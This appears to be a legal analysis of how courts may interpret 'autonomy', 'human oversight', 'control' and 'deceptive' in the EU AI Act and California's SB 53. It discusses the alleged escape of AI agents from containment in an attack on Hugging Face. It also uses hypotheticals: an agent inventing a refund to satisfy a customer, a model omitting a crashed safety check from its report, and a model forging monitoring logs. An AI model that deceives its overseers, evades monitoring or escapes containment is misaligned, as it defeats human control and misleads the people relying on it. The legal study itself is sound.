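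The Act's list of high-risk uses supports the same conclusion. Annex III includes AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud. Lenders had used regression scorecards for decades when the legislature wrote that entry, and they still use them widely for consumer loans. If regression did not count, the entry would not cover many of the systems that decide who gets a loan. The CJEU objected to a comparable gap in *SCHUFA*, and in *UsedSoft* it refused to let suppliers avoid a rule by relabelling their contracts.

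Annex III's entry on credit scoring covers "AI systems" used for that purpose, so it assumes that a system has already met the definition and does not prove the point by itself. The entry would still apply to lenders that use decision trees or neural networks. The list is good evidence of what the legislature was worried about, but weaker evidence of how it understood "infers".

A broad reading would also burden companies less than industry fears. The Commission notes that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act, because most duties depend on how risky the use is. A shop that uses regression to forecast umbrella demand would have an AI system but very likely no duties.

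### *Yettel Bulgaria*: the wrong case for the question

The first national court to refer questions about the AI Act to the CJEU did so in a case where Yettel, a Bulgarian telecoms company, had sued a customer over unpaid bills. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025), the customer argued that the company's automatic calculation of fees fell under Article 86(1), the Act's right to an explanation. The court did not ask the CJEU what "infers" means.

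The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) lists 17 questions that the Sofia District Court sent to the EU Court of Justice in November 2024. The Sofia court asked, among other things, whether the customer may learn which algorithm produced the invoices, whether a judge may demand the source code, and whether lawyers "with high moral and ethical standards" must take part in running such a system. Several questions concern only consumer law, such as how to calculate compensation when a contract ends early.

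Automated invoicing is probably not enough for the Act to apply, though the Sofia court seems to have assumed it is. Software that multiplies minutes by a tariff and adds a termination fee applies rules that people wrote, which is Level 0 on any version of the scale. Article 86 also covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and mobile phone billing is not on the list. Unless Yettel's software did something more elaborate, the CJEU could answer the questions about Article 86 without discussing regression or machine learning.

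The Sofia court made a second reference in the same dispute in July 2025. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026) records that the CJEU found it manifestly inadmissible on 18 December 2025, because the Sofia court had not adequately explained why it needed an answer or how the EU provisions related to Bulgarian law. That order does not interpret the AI Act. In May 2026, Adam Leon Smith's *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (2026) still described the original reference as undecided, and said it could not succeed under Article 86, at least not yet. The Act's general application date was 2 August 2026, long after the dispute over the bills began.

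Another reference from the same court comes slightly closer to the definition. It arose from a dispute between two insurers in which an expert witness used software to prepare a report. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, which lists the case as pending, reproduces a question about whether a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence" can be a high-risk AI system. The question treats automation and AI as alternatives. The CJEU could correct that briefly by holding that automation without inference does not make a program an AI system, but it may first decide that the Act did not yet apply.

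### How the CJEU is likely to rule

A more suitable case, such as one where a lender refuses to comply with the Act, arguing that its scorecard does not infer, may not arise for some years. The Act exempts some high-risk systems that were already on the market until their developers change them significantly, so lenders with old scorecards may have nothing to contest for a while.

When the question reaches the CJEU, the judges will probably ask whether people alone determined how the system turns inputs into outputs, rather than adopt a scale of levels, and they will probably consider the whole process of building it. Under that test, a scorecard whose bins come from a decision tree is almost certainly an AI system. A scorecard with hand-drawn bins and regression weights probably is too, because of the word "solely", the entry in Annex III and how easily lenders could otherwise avoid the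 Act, but this second forecast is much less certain. The judges would probably keep averages and simple trend lines outside the Act by calling them basic data processing, even though no clear mathematical line separates them from the methods it would cover.

The facts of the first case could change the result. If experts had set the weights themselves and used regression only to check them, the lender would have a good chance of winning. Drafting documents showing that the legislature removed the term "logistic regression" to exclude the technique would also help lenders, more than the term's absence alone does.

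The Commission could also influence the outcome. In May 2026 it published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk and asked for practical examples, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Seeks Feedback on High-Risk AI Classification Guidelines*. If it used a regression scorecard as an example of a high-risk system, lenders could no longer rely on paragraph 42 with much confidence. If it said clearly that regression is excluded, national authorities would probably leave such scorecards alone, and the question might reach the CJEU only through a rejected borrower's claim. The legislature could also rewrite the definition. It has already shown that it is willing to reopen the Act, since the Council gave final approval to a package of simplified AI rules in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

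## What will courts take "autonomy", "human oversight" and "control" to mean?

A lender that loses the argument over "infers" would probably also fail if it argued that its scorecard has no autonomy because an employee types in every application and approves every result. Article 3(1) of the AI Act defines an AI system as operating "with varying levels of autonomy", and almost any software is autonomous enough for that definition and for SB 53's definition of a model. Autonomy matters more in the parts of SB 53 that describe dangerous events, where a company's duty to report can depend on whether any human was overseeing a model or whether its developer had lost control of it.

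### Learning, or acting alone

Computer scientists often connect autonomy with learning. Poretschkin and Naeven cite a textbook definition under which an agent is more autonomous the more it relies on its own observations and learning, and the less on knowledge that its designer supplied. In the AI Act, the word is closer to automation. Recital 12 describes autonomy as some independence from human involvement and an ability to operate without human intervention. The two senses sort machines differently:

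| Machine | Learns from experience? | Acts without human intervention? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with fixed rules | No | Yes |
| Spam filter that retrains on users' corrections | Yes | Yes |
| Scan-reading model that learns from confirmed diagnoses, with a doctor approving each result | Yes | Partly |
| Crane that moves only while somebody holds the lever | No | No |

The wording of Article 3(1) favours the legal sense of autonomy. If autonomy meant learning after deployment, the definition would require adaptiveness, but it makes adaptiveness optional.

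American judges have also used "autonomy" in the sense of acting alone. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas repeated a description of Anthropic's Claude models as able to "act autonomously, executing tasks without requiring ongoing user direction". He was describing the technology and didn't have to interpret the word, so his usage is only evidence of how a judge would naturally understand it.

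Under the Commission's guidelines, a system needs little autonomy to meet the definition in Article 3(1) of the AI Act. A system that needs people to type in its inputs still has "some degree of independence of action", provided that no human controls or exactly specifies the output. The lender's scorecard therefore has enough autonomy even though an employee types in the applications and approves the results, because it produces each score by itself. Genuine human review could still take the lender's decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies to decisions, but it wouldn't change whether the software meets Article 3(1).

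Poretschkin and Naeven point out that conventional software passes this test too. A payroll program, for example, calculates thousands of salaries overnight with nobody watching. They also note that the guidelines allow a narrower reading. If programmers wrote every rule in the payroll program, they arguably specified its output exactly, so it would lack autonomy. But autonomy would then mean much the same as inference, and the Commission says the two go "hand in hand". On either reading, a court could find that the word rarely decides a case by itself.

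### Could the level be zero?

A lawyer could argue that "varying levels of autonomy" includes systems with no autonomy at all and therefore excludes nothing. In the same way, a school might say that its new pupils have "varying levels of French" when some have none.

In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) read the phrase as a range from agents that need a person to confirm every action to fully autonomous ones. Even an agent that needs every action confirmed does something by itself, since it proposes the action. Recital 12 also refers to "some" independence. European and American courts avoid readings that leave part of a law with no effect, and this phrase would have no effect if a system with no autonomy could satisfy it. SB 53 has no recital to settle the point, but a California judge would apply the same presumption. The answer matters little in practice, because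 it is hard to imagine a system that works out how to generate its outputs while a person controls everything it does.

Judges are unlikely to accept a developer's argument that "autonomy" has the technical meaning given in the standard ISO/IEC 22989. The standard ranks systems by how automated they are and reserves "autonomy" for a system that can change its own goals or intended field of use without outside control. Nannini and colleagues call that capability "the domain of science fiction". Under that definition, neither law would apply to any existing system, but the legislators plainly thought they were regulating something. The word "levels" would also make no sense if autonomy existed only at the top of the scale.

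A judge applying these definitions can hold that any automation is enough, and so avoid deciding how much is too much, as the Supreme Court avoided deciding it in *Duguid*. The event terms in SB 53 don't allow this, because one of them depends on the word "meaningful".

### "No meaningful human oversight"

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" partly by whether a frontier model does any of three things: (1) gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; (2) carries out, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or (3) evades the control of its developer or user.

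The grammar of the oversight provision favours developers. The state would have to show that oversight, intervention and supervision were all missing, just as a shop that sells "no beer, wine or spirits" sells none of them. "Meaningful" presumably applies to all three nouns, under the canon applied in *Duguid*. A developer could therefore avoid the provision by proving a meaningful amount of any one of them, but a token amount of each would not be enough.

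The Amsterdam judgment against Uber, which could not show that its fraud reviews were more than symbolic, is a useful guide to what "meaningful" requires. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. A provider can meet that requirement before anything has gone wrong, whereas the Californian provision concerns a particular piece of conduct. Under the Californian provision, the ability to stop a system counts for little if nobody knew there was a reason to stop it.

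Many developers rely on other AI systems to monitor their agents. Because SB 53 specifies *human* oversight, an automated monitor can't satisfy the provision by itself, but one whose alerts employees read and act on could. The developer's records would then be important. A log showing that staff stopped 40 suspicious runs in a month would be good evidence of oversight, but the state could use the log against the developer if it showed that nobody opened the alerts.

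SB 53 doesn't specify whose oversight counts. If a criminal guides a model through each step of an attack on a bank, a human is closely supervising the model's conduct, so the attack would fall outside the provision. The legislature may well have intended this, since the provision seems aimed at models that act alone. The attack could still count if the model had evaded its developer's control.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*: the supervisor who looked away

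The best-known American verdict on failed human supervision concerns a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot steers and adjusts the car's speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car drove through a T-junction at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, who was standing beside the vehicle, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

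Tesla blamed McGee alone, pointing out that he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, did too little to keep them attentive and exaggerated what it could do. On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, with Tesla's share about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said after the verdict that it would appeal.

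The jurors had to decide whether defects in the car's design and warnings contributed to the crash, not whether the car was autonomous or who controlled it. Their verdict therefore sets no precedent on what these terms mean, but it suggests how ordinary people react when a company argues that a human should have been watching. They blamed the human more, but still held the company responsible for relying on him.

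A jury can divide fault into percentages, but SB 53's oversight provision requires a yes-or-no answer about whether oversight was "meaningful". If the same jurors were asked whether McGee was providing "meaningful" supervision while he looked for his phone, most would probably say no, even though supervising was his job. A developer that had assigned engineers to watch its agents would face the same difficulty if the engineers were looking elsewhere.

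### What "control" means

"Control" can mean the ability to direct something or the act of directing it. McGee never lost control of the car in the first sense, because he could have braked at any moment, but in the second sense nobody was controlling it. SB 53 doesn't define "control" or "loss of control", although loss of control is one of its four kinds of critical safety incident.

In the statute, "loss of control" most likely refers to how a model behaves rather than to who possesses it. Two other passages in the text, which AGORA reproduces, support this reading. The legislature's findings mention risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions" and give hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. Of these, loss of control best fits "malfunctions". The statute also lists the theft of model weights as a separate kind of incident. A developer does lose control of a stolen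 copy, but the legislature would have had little reason to list theft separately if it had meant that kind of loss.

A judge could borrow the definition in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, which describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This is a test of ability, but the word "reliably" makes loss of control easier to show, because a developer that can stop a model only when it happens to notice a problem can't do so reliably. The code has no authority in California, but it is evidence of how people in the field used the phrase shortly before the legislature adopted SB 53.

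A developer might also rely on the distinction between model and system. If an agent escapes onto the internet while the model's weights stay on the company's servers, the company could say that it lost control of the agent but not of the model. That reading would leave the provision with almost nothing to cover, because a model can only act through the software around it. SB 53 also refers repeatedly to models that "engage" in conduct or evade control.

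"Evading" raises a different question, whether the state must prove anything about the model's purpose. People who evade tax or the police usually mean to, but a fault can evade an inspector without any intention. SB 53 covers deceptive techniques in a separate provision, so evading probably doesn't require deception. An American appeals court recently considered a similar question about the verb "manipulate".

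### Anthropic and the power to restrict a model

Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance, and the company refused to relax those terms for the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. In March 2026 the department excluded Claude from its supply chain under a 2018 procurement law. That law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how it works.

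On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears challenges under this law, upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Katsas relied on Anthropic's admission that it encodes restrictions into Claude to prevent tasks it doesn't want Claude to perform. These restrictions had stopped government users more than once. As an example, he said that Anthropic has blocked Claude from making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. He also described how the company trains Claude to follow a written constitution.

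Anthropic argued that the definition was about hostile actors. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean declining to allow something. It found that neither verb requires a bad motive, so it looked at what Anthropic does rather than why.

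In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read the law as aimed at "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", and objected that the majority had turned any contractor willing and able to enforce an unwelcome contract term into a security risk. The majority's reading has some support in the text, because Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs. But Henderson's reading explains the word "otherwise" better, because most readers would expect "otherwise manipulate" to cover acts similar to the sabotage and theft of data listed before it.

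Arguments that a reading of the law would have absurd consequences had succeeded in *Van Buren* and *Amazon v. Perplexity*, which both concerned a criminal law. The statute here was about procurement, and the judges were reluctant to second-guess the military. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, when the judges refused to suspend the exclusion in April, they contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the prospect of judges managing how the department obtains AI during a war.

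The ruling matters for "control" because the majority treated training as a way for a developer to control what its model does when a customer uses it. Lawyers suing a developer over its model's behaviour will want to quote that, and the developer will probably respond by quoting the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Anthropic's lawyer said at the hearing that the company could not alter its tools without the military's permission, and that judges called the model "unpredictable" and a "black box". The government had argued that Anthropic might cut off the military at any time, but Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Katsas set that worry aside and concentrated on the model's unpredictability.

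These descriptions are compatible because a developer can shape a model's general tendencies before delivery and still be unable to determine what it will do on a particular occasion. SB 53's provisions on control concern particular occasions, so the ruling is weak evidence that a developer who trained a model was in control of it when something went wrong.

It also shows how SB 53's phrase "developer or user" could be misread. If evading control requires no motive, then on a very literal reading a model evades its user's control whenever it refuses an instruction because its developer trained it to refuse. A judge should reject that reading, because refusing openly is not evading and because the restrictions that counted against Anthropic in Washington include the kind of safeguard SB 53 is meant to encourage.

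The decision may not last. In August, Judge Rita Lin, who is also the judge in *Mobley v. Workday*, had ruled for Anthropic on a parallel designation under a different law. She found that the designation rested on an "empty invocation of national security". On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would grant the rehearing, based on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings in favour of the executive. However, full-court rehearings are rare, and three cases are a small sample.

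### The Hugging Face attack under SB 53

California officials said that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The table shows how close it came under each provision, if the models were frontier models and the state's allegations are true.

| Kind of event | Does the alleged conduct fit? | Harm required | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights | Unclear; agents gained control of critical systems inside OpenAI | Death or bodily injury | Proof that agents reached the weights and somebody was hurt as a result |
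| Cyberattack without meaningful human oversight | Probably | Over 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Corrupted files that spread from Hugging Face to thousands of companies |
| Evading the developer's control | Probably | The same | The same |
| Loss of control | Probably | Death or bodily injury | One patient injured because a hospital's software failed |

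OpenAI could argue that there was human oversight because its staff designed the test, started the agents and had monitoring in place. But the provision refers to oversight of the conduct, and the conduct was an attack that OpenAI allegedly learned about from the victim. Evidence that an employee had watched the attack and tried to stop it would help OpenAI on this provision, though it would raise difficult questions for OpenAI on other issues in the case.

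The agents also left an environment that OpenAI had built to contain them, which is a natural example of evading control. OpenAI's position would be stronger if the agents had faced no barrier and had used an internet connection left open by mistake.

The attack does not meet SB 53's harm threshold. None of the reported allegations involves a death or an injury, and a billion dollars of property damage is hard to reach. SB 53 counts intangible property, so destroyed data would qualify. But if an agent merely copies data, the owner still has it, and the cost of investigating a break-in is not obviously "damage to, or loss of, property". The damage must also come from a single incident. California could argue that agents that coordinated on one message board caused one incident, while OpenAI would argue that each target was a separate incident.

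A lawyer for the state might try to avoid the threshold. One kind of critical safety incident is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", a phrase that doesn't repeat the figures. The lawyer could argue that any harm is enough if the attack was of a type that could foreseeably have cost a billion dollars. This reading is possible but strained, because few people would say that the risk of losing a house had materialised when a fire only scorched a curtain.

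The loss-of-control provision would apply with the smallest change in the facts, a single injured person. Suppose a hospital used a model stored on Hugging Face to sort urgent scans, the attack took the service offline, and a patient suffered a stroke that doctors would otherwise have prevented. OpenAI would have had to report the incident unless it could show that it had kept control or that something else caused the injury. The remaining kind of critical safety incident, in which a model deceives its developer, requires no injury.

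SB 53's words about control also matter before anyone is hurt. A large developer's safety framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer also must not make materially misleading statements about such risks. These duties depend on whether a risk is "foreseeable and material". After July 2026, OpenAI would struggle to argue that the risk of an unsupervised cyberattack by its own agents is neither foreseeable nor material.

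### How courts are likely to read each term

The meaning of "autonomy" is the easiest of the three to predict. Courts applying either law will very probably require only that a system have some ability to produce outputs or take actions without a human controlling each one, because a stricter test would conflict with Recital 12 of the EU law and defeat the purpose of the California statute. A legislature could add a minimum level of autonomy, but a court is unlikely to do so.

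A California judge will probably take "meaningful human oversight" to require that a person had enough information, time and authority to change what the model did. Otherwise the word "meaningful" would add nothing, and courts already ask similar questions about human review of automated decisions. An official standard on monitoring agents could make the test more lenient or more demanding, depending on whether it accepted periodic checks. Judges reading Article 14 of the AI Act are likely to ask whether the system was designed to give people the same information, time and authority.

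How courts will read "evading control" is less certain. A judge will probably require proof that the model got past some restriction, but not that it intended to, because intent is hard to prove for software and section 5(b) of SB 53 calls for liberal construction. If the full D.C. Circuit adopted Henderson's approach to "manipulate", developers would have a reasonable argument that "evading" also implies a purpose, although a California court would not have to follow that decision.

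"Loss of control" is the hardest of these terms. Courts will most likely find that a developer lost control if it couldn't, in practice, direct or stop a model during the period that matters, even if it could have switched the model off had it known what was happening. Under that test, a company would lose if it didn't know about an attack for days, but not if its agent ignored one instruction and stopped at the next. *People v. OpenAI* is the main reason this forecast could be wrong. If OpenAI's letters to the state used "loss of control" for brief and minor failures, the state could cite them as evidence that the industry uses the phrase much more broadly.

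## What will courts take "objectives" and "deceptive" to mean when the actor is a machine?

A judge can probably decide whether a model evaded its developer's control without asking what the model was trying to do. That question is harder to avoid with "objectives" and "deceptive", which in everyday speech usually describe someone with a mind. The AI Act and SB 53 both define AI partly by its "explicit or implicit objectives", and SB 53 requires developers to report certain incidents in which a model uses "deceptive techniques" against them. Courts have so far avoided deciding whether software has a mind, mostly by judging what a human knew instead.

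### Objectives and intended purpose

According to the European Commission's guidelines, explicit objectives are goals that a developer encodes directly, for example by having the training software maximise a reward. Implicit objectives are unstated goals that people can deduce from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions. They may arise from the training data or from the system's interaction with its environment.

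Neither kind of objective requires the software to want anything, so a developer can't avoid the Act by arguing that its model has no desires. The phrase excludes hardly any software from either law, because an observer can infer some goal from the behaviour of almost any useful program.

The guidelines distinguish a system's objectives from its intended purpose, which Article 3(12) of the Act defines as the use its provider intends. In their example, a company's virtual assistant has the objectives of answering questions about a set of documents accurately and with few failures. Its intended purpose might be to help one department with certain tasks, and doing so also depends on things outside the software, such as the instructions for use. SB 53 doesn't define "intended purpose", though developers must list a new frontier model's "intended uses" in its transparency report.

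Suppose a developer sells an agent that answers complaints for online shops. According to the manual, the agent is meant to solve customers' problems. One shop instructs it not to promise refunds above €50 without a manager's approval. During training, software rewarded the model whenever a simulated customer closed the conversation and marked it as satisfactory. The agent tells a customer that an €80 refund is on its way, although it has not ordered one or asked a manager. The customer is satisfied and closes the chat.

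| Possible objective | In the example | Closest category in the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's goal | Solve customers' problems | Intended purpose |
| The shop's instruction | Promise no refund above €50 without approval | An input, or an objective that arises in use |
| The behaviour rewarded in training | Conversations that end with a satisfied customer | Explicit objective |

A court that followed the guidelines would probably call the reward the system's objective, because it is the only one of the three that the developer encoded as something to maximise. But the reward, a satisfaction score, was calculated only during training, and training may have left the agent with a slightly different tendency, such as saying whatever ends a conversation quickly. A judge could treat that tendency as an implicit objective. An expert who had read 10,000 of the agent's conversations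 would then be more useful than one who had seen only the reward formula.

The choice wouldn't affect whether the AI Act applies. In a lawsuit over the refund, the judge would use whichever goal mattered to the claim. If the shop sued the developer for selling a faulty agent, the manual and the instruction would show what the agent should have done, and the reward would help explain why it didn't. The developer could hardly defend itself by saying that the agent had achieved its objective.

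### The programmer's knowledge: *Quoine v B2C2*

In *Quoine v B2C2*, the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) had to decide whose state of mind counted in 13 trades that two computer programs had made with each other. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2, a trading firm, used software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone. The software based its prices on other traders' orders, and Boonen gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, in case those orders ran out.

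In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program, which stopped placing orders. That program had done about 98% of the exchange's market-making, the buying and selling that keeps a market supplied, so the exchange gradually ran short of orders. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. This was B2C2's fallback price, about 250 times the market rate.

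Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued that a contract can be void if one side knows that the other is mistaken about a fundamental term. But nobody at B2C2 had known that the trades were happening, so the majority looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew. It did this because B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input, and did only what Boonen had programmed it to do.

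The majority asked whether Boonen had set the fallback price knowing, or having reason to know, that only a mistaken buyer would accept it, and whether he was acting to exploit that mistake. They found that he mainly wanted to keep his software running and protect B2C2 against unexpected events. They also held that the customers had been wrong about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

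Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. He thought the answer was obvious, because Boonen had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote, and traders should not have to accept whatever a malfunctioning computer does.

The majority's approach fits trained models badly, mainly because it depends on a person having decided on the output. Boonen chose the number 10, so the judges could ask him why. But nobody at the developer chose to tell the customer that an €80 refund was coming, and the engineer who designed the reward may never have thought of it. If courts looked only at what programmers had in mind, a company that used a trained model would rarely count as knowing about anyone's mistake. Randomness adds only a little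 to the difficulty, since developers can largely switch it off.

The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop further for a computer with "a mind of its own". The law has not settled whose mental state should count when a party makes a contract through such a system, a gap that *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* calls the "Knowledge Issue". English lawyers have the same problem. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, drafted a definition of AI that describes almost the opposite of Boonen's program. According to CMS's *UKJT consultation*, the definition's elements are an unpredictable relationship between input and output, opaque reasoning and limited control by the user.

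The taskforce published its final statement on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The statement covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. Since *Derry v Peek* (1889), deceit in English law has required that whoever said something false knew it was false or didn't care whether it was true. A customer suing for deceit over the refund would have to show that a person had that knowledge or indifference.

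One part of *Quoine* does apply to trained models, which is that the relevant period runs from the programming until the contract is made, and the knowledge of whoever is running the software counts too. A developer that discovers in March that its agent invents refunds, and leaves it running until June, can't rely on having been ignorant in January. In its complaint against OpenAI, the California Attorney General's Office similarly attributes knowledge to the company. It alleges that the models often take "deceptive" actions to complete their tasks, and that OpenAI is "well aware" of this.

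### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose that courts stop looking for a state of mind in software. They worry that companies could otherwise avoid liability by handing work to programs that have no intentions. They suggest two methods that the law already uses for people and corporations:

- Courts can ascribe an intention, by presuming that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does.
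- Courts can apply an objective standard of behaviour. Where the law would require proof that a human acted knowingly or recklessly, they would ask whether the people who designed, maintained or used the program took reasonable care.

Either way, humans and companies are held liable. Ayres and Balkin argue that the law requires proof of a guilty mind mainly to protect human freedom. For example, an American politician who sues for defamation has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, because people who feared being sued for honest mistakes would say less. Programs don't have that fear, so when a chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime, Ayres and Balkin compare its developer to the maker of a badly designed product rather than to a careless journalist.

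The argument about fear is incomplete because, although a chatbot doesn't censor itself, its developer can make it refuse all questions about politicians. Users would then lose accurate answers as well as false ones. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law doesn't excuse a person's deliberate lies just because listeners want to hear them, but this doesn't address the loss of accurate answers. A standard of reasonable care doesn't require a developer to prevent every error, so it would limit that loss but not eliminate it.

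*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) calls their proposal "metaphysical denial" and offers the best reply to it. The paper argues that legal intent has never described what goes on inside a mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), the court made a man sell his farm even though he said he had agreed to the sale as a joke, because his words and conduct had looked serious. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing employees' knowledge to them. If intent is a tool for assigning responsibility, judges can sometimes treat a machine's conduct as intentional without believing that the machine has thoughts.

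Gervais and Nay propose that judges consider five factors: how independently the system acts, whether it keeps pursuing a goal, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and where its owner uses it. To test persistence, they told an AI agent to build a web server with a login system, then introduced obstacles such as missing software and corrupted settings. In 50 trials the agent never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up, and it rarely simply repeated a command that had failed. It succeeded most often when all four kinds of obstacle occurred at once, because it abandoned its tools and tried something new, such as another programming language.

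This is decent evidence of flexible, goal-directed behaviour, but weaker evidence of intent than they suggest. Satellite navigation also keeps the same destination after every wrong turn, though it can't invent new ways to travel. The agent's goal in the experiment came from its instructions, so the results don't show whether an agent would conceal something on its own initiative. Opacity is also an odd factor, because it doesn't make a process more purposeful. It does make a human's fault harder to prove, which may justify relaxing the rules of evidence.

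The two proposals are closer than the phrase "metaphysical denial" implies. Ayres and Balkin would also ascribe intentions to software where necessary, and Gervais and Nay also leave responsibility with humans. They differ mainly on whether a court should examine the developer's care or the machine's conduct. In most injury lawsuits, the developer's care is the better thing to examine because judges know how to assess it. But SB 53 can require even the most careful developer to report an incident, so reasonable care can't determine what "deceptive" means in that statute.

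### SB 53's provision on deceptive models

This is the only one of the four kinds of critical safety incident that requires no actual harm. In the text AGORA reproduces, it covers a frontier model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer "to subvert the controls or monitoring" the developer has in place. This counts only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" and happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

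The refund agent would not qualify, because it misled a customer rather than its developer. An agent can also avoid surveillance without deceiving anyone. A burglar who smashes a security camera has only disabled it, but one who feeds it a recording of an empty room has deceived the guard. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face only switched off alerts, OpenAI could argue that they subverted its monitoring without deception. The state would have a better case if they had disguised their actions.

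Judges could read "deceptive" as a test of effect or of state of mind. If the test is effect, a technique is deceptive if it is likely to give the developer a false belief and thereby weakens its controls or monitoring. California's Unfair Competition Law, which is in the same code as SB 53's main provisions, already works this way. This reading also fits the legislature's drafting. A developer that makes a false statement about catastrophic risk has a defence if the statement was reasonable and in good faith, but the provision on deceptive models has no such exception for state of mind.

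The 15-day reporting deadline also supports this reading. It runs from the discovery of an incident, and a developer could postpone that discovery almost indefinitely if it first had to establish what its model intended. Outsiders would struggle to challenge the delay, because members of the public can report incidents but rarely see a laboratory's logs. The Attorney General's office told Fortune in February that it couldn't confirm or deny investigations.

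If a court reads the law to require intent, the state would also have to show that the model misled its developer *in order to* get around the controls. "To subvert" normally expresses a purpose, and "techniques" suggests a method rather than a mistake. Article 5 of the AI Act, by comparison, bans certain AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour. A developer could argue that California's legislature would have written "or the effect" if it had meant to cover effects as well as purposes.

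A purpose doesn't always require a mind. Some orchids attract male wasps with flowers that resemble females, and botanists call this deception without supposing the orchids planned it. A judge could likewise ask what function a machine's false information served.

### A missing failure and a test for something else

Suppose a developer has a model run 20 safety checks on its successor. One check, which tests whether the successor could help someone make a dangerous virus, crashes. The model's report lists 19 passes and ends with "all checks complete", so the engineers relax their monitoring of the successor.

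If "deceptive" is judged by effect, this report probably qualifies. The developer could object that leaving something out is not a technique. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), a securities fraud case, the Supreme Court distinguished pure silence from half-truths by comparing a child who doesn't mention eating a whole cake with one who admits to having had dessert. The report is like the second child's statement, because "all checks complete" makes the list of passes misleading. The subject of the missing check also matters, since leaving a crash out of a report on payroll software would not demonstrate any catastrophic risk.

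If a court took "deceptive" to require intent, the state would need more evidence. Engineers could repeat the task several hundred times. If the model left out crashes in 60% of runs where a crash would stop the project, but in only 3% of runs where a crash would have no consequences, the omissions would appear to serve a purpose. If the rates were the same, the model would probably be bad at summarising long logs. Its written reasoning might also help show intent, but models sometimes omit what influenced them.

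Suppose a developer tests how well a model can break into an imitation bank. The model finds the program that records its actions and sends that program false entries, so that the model appears idle. This would probably count as deception under both readings, because a model is unlikely to forge a convincing log by accident. The dispute would be about the exception for evaluations.

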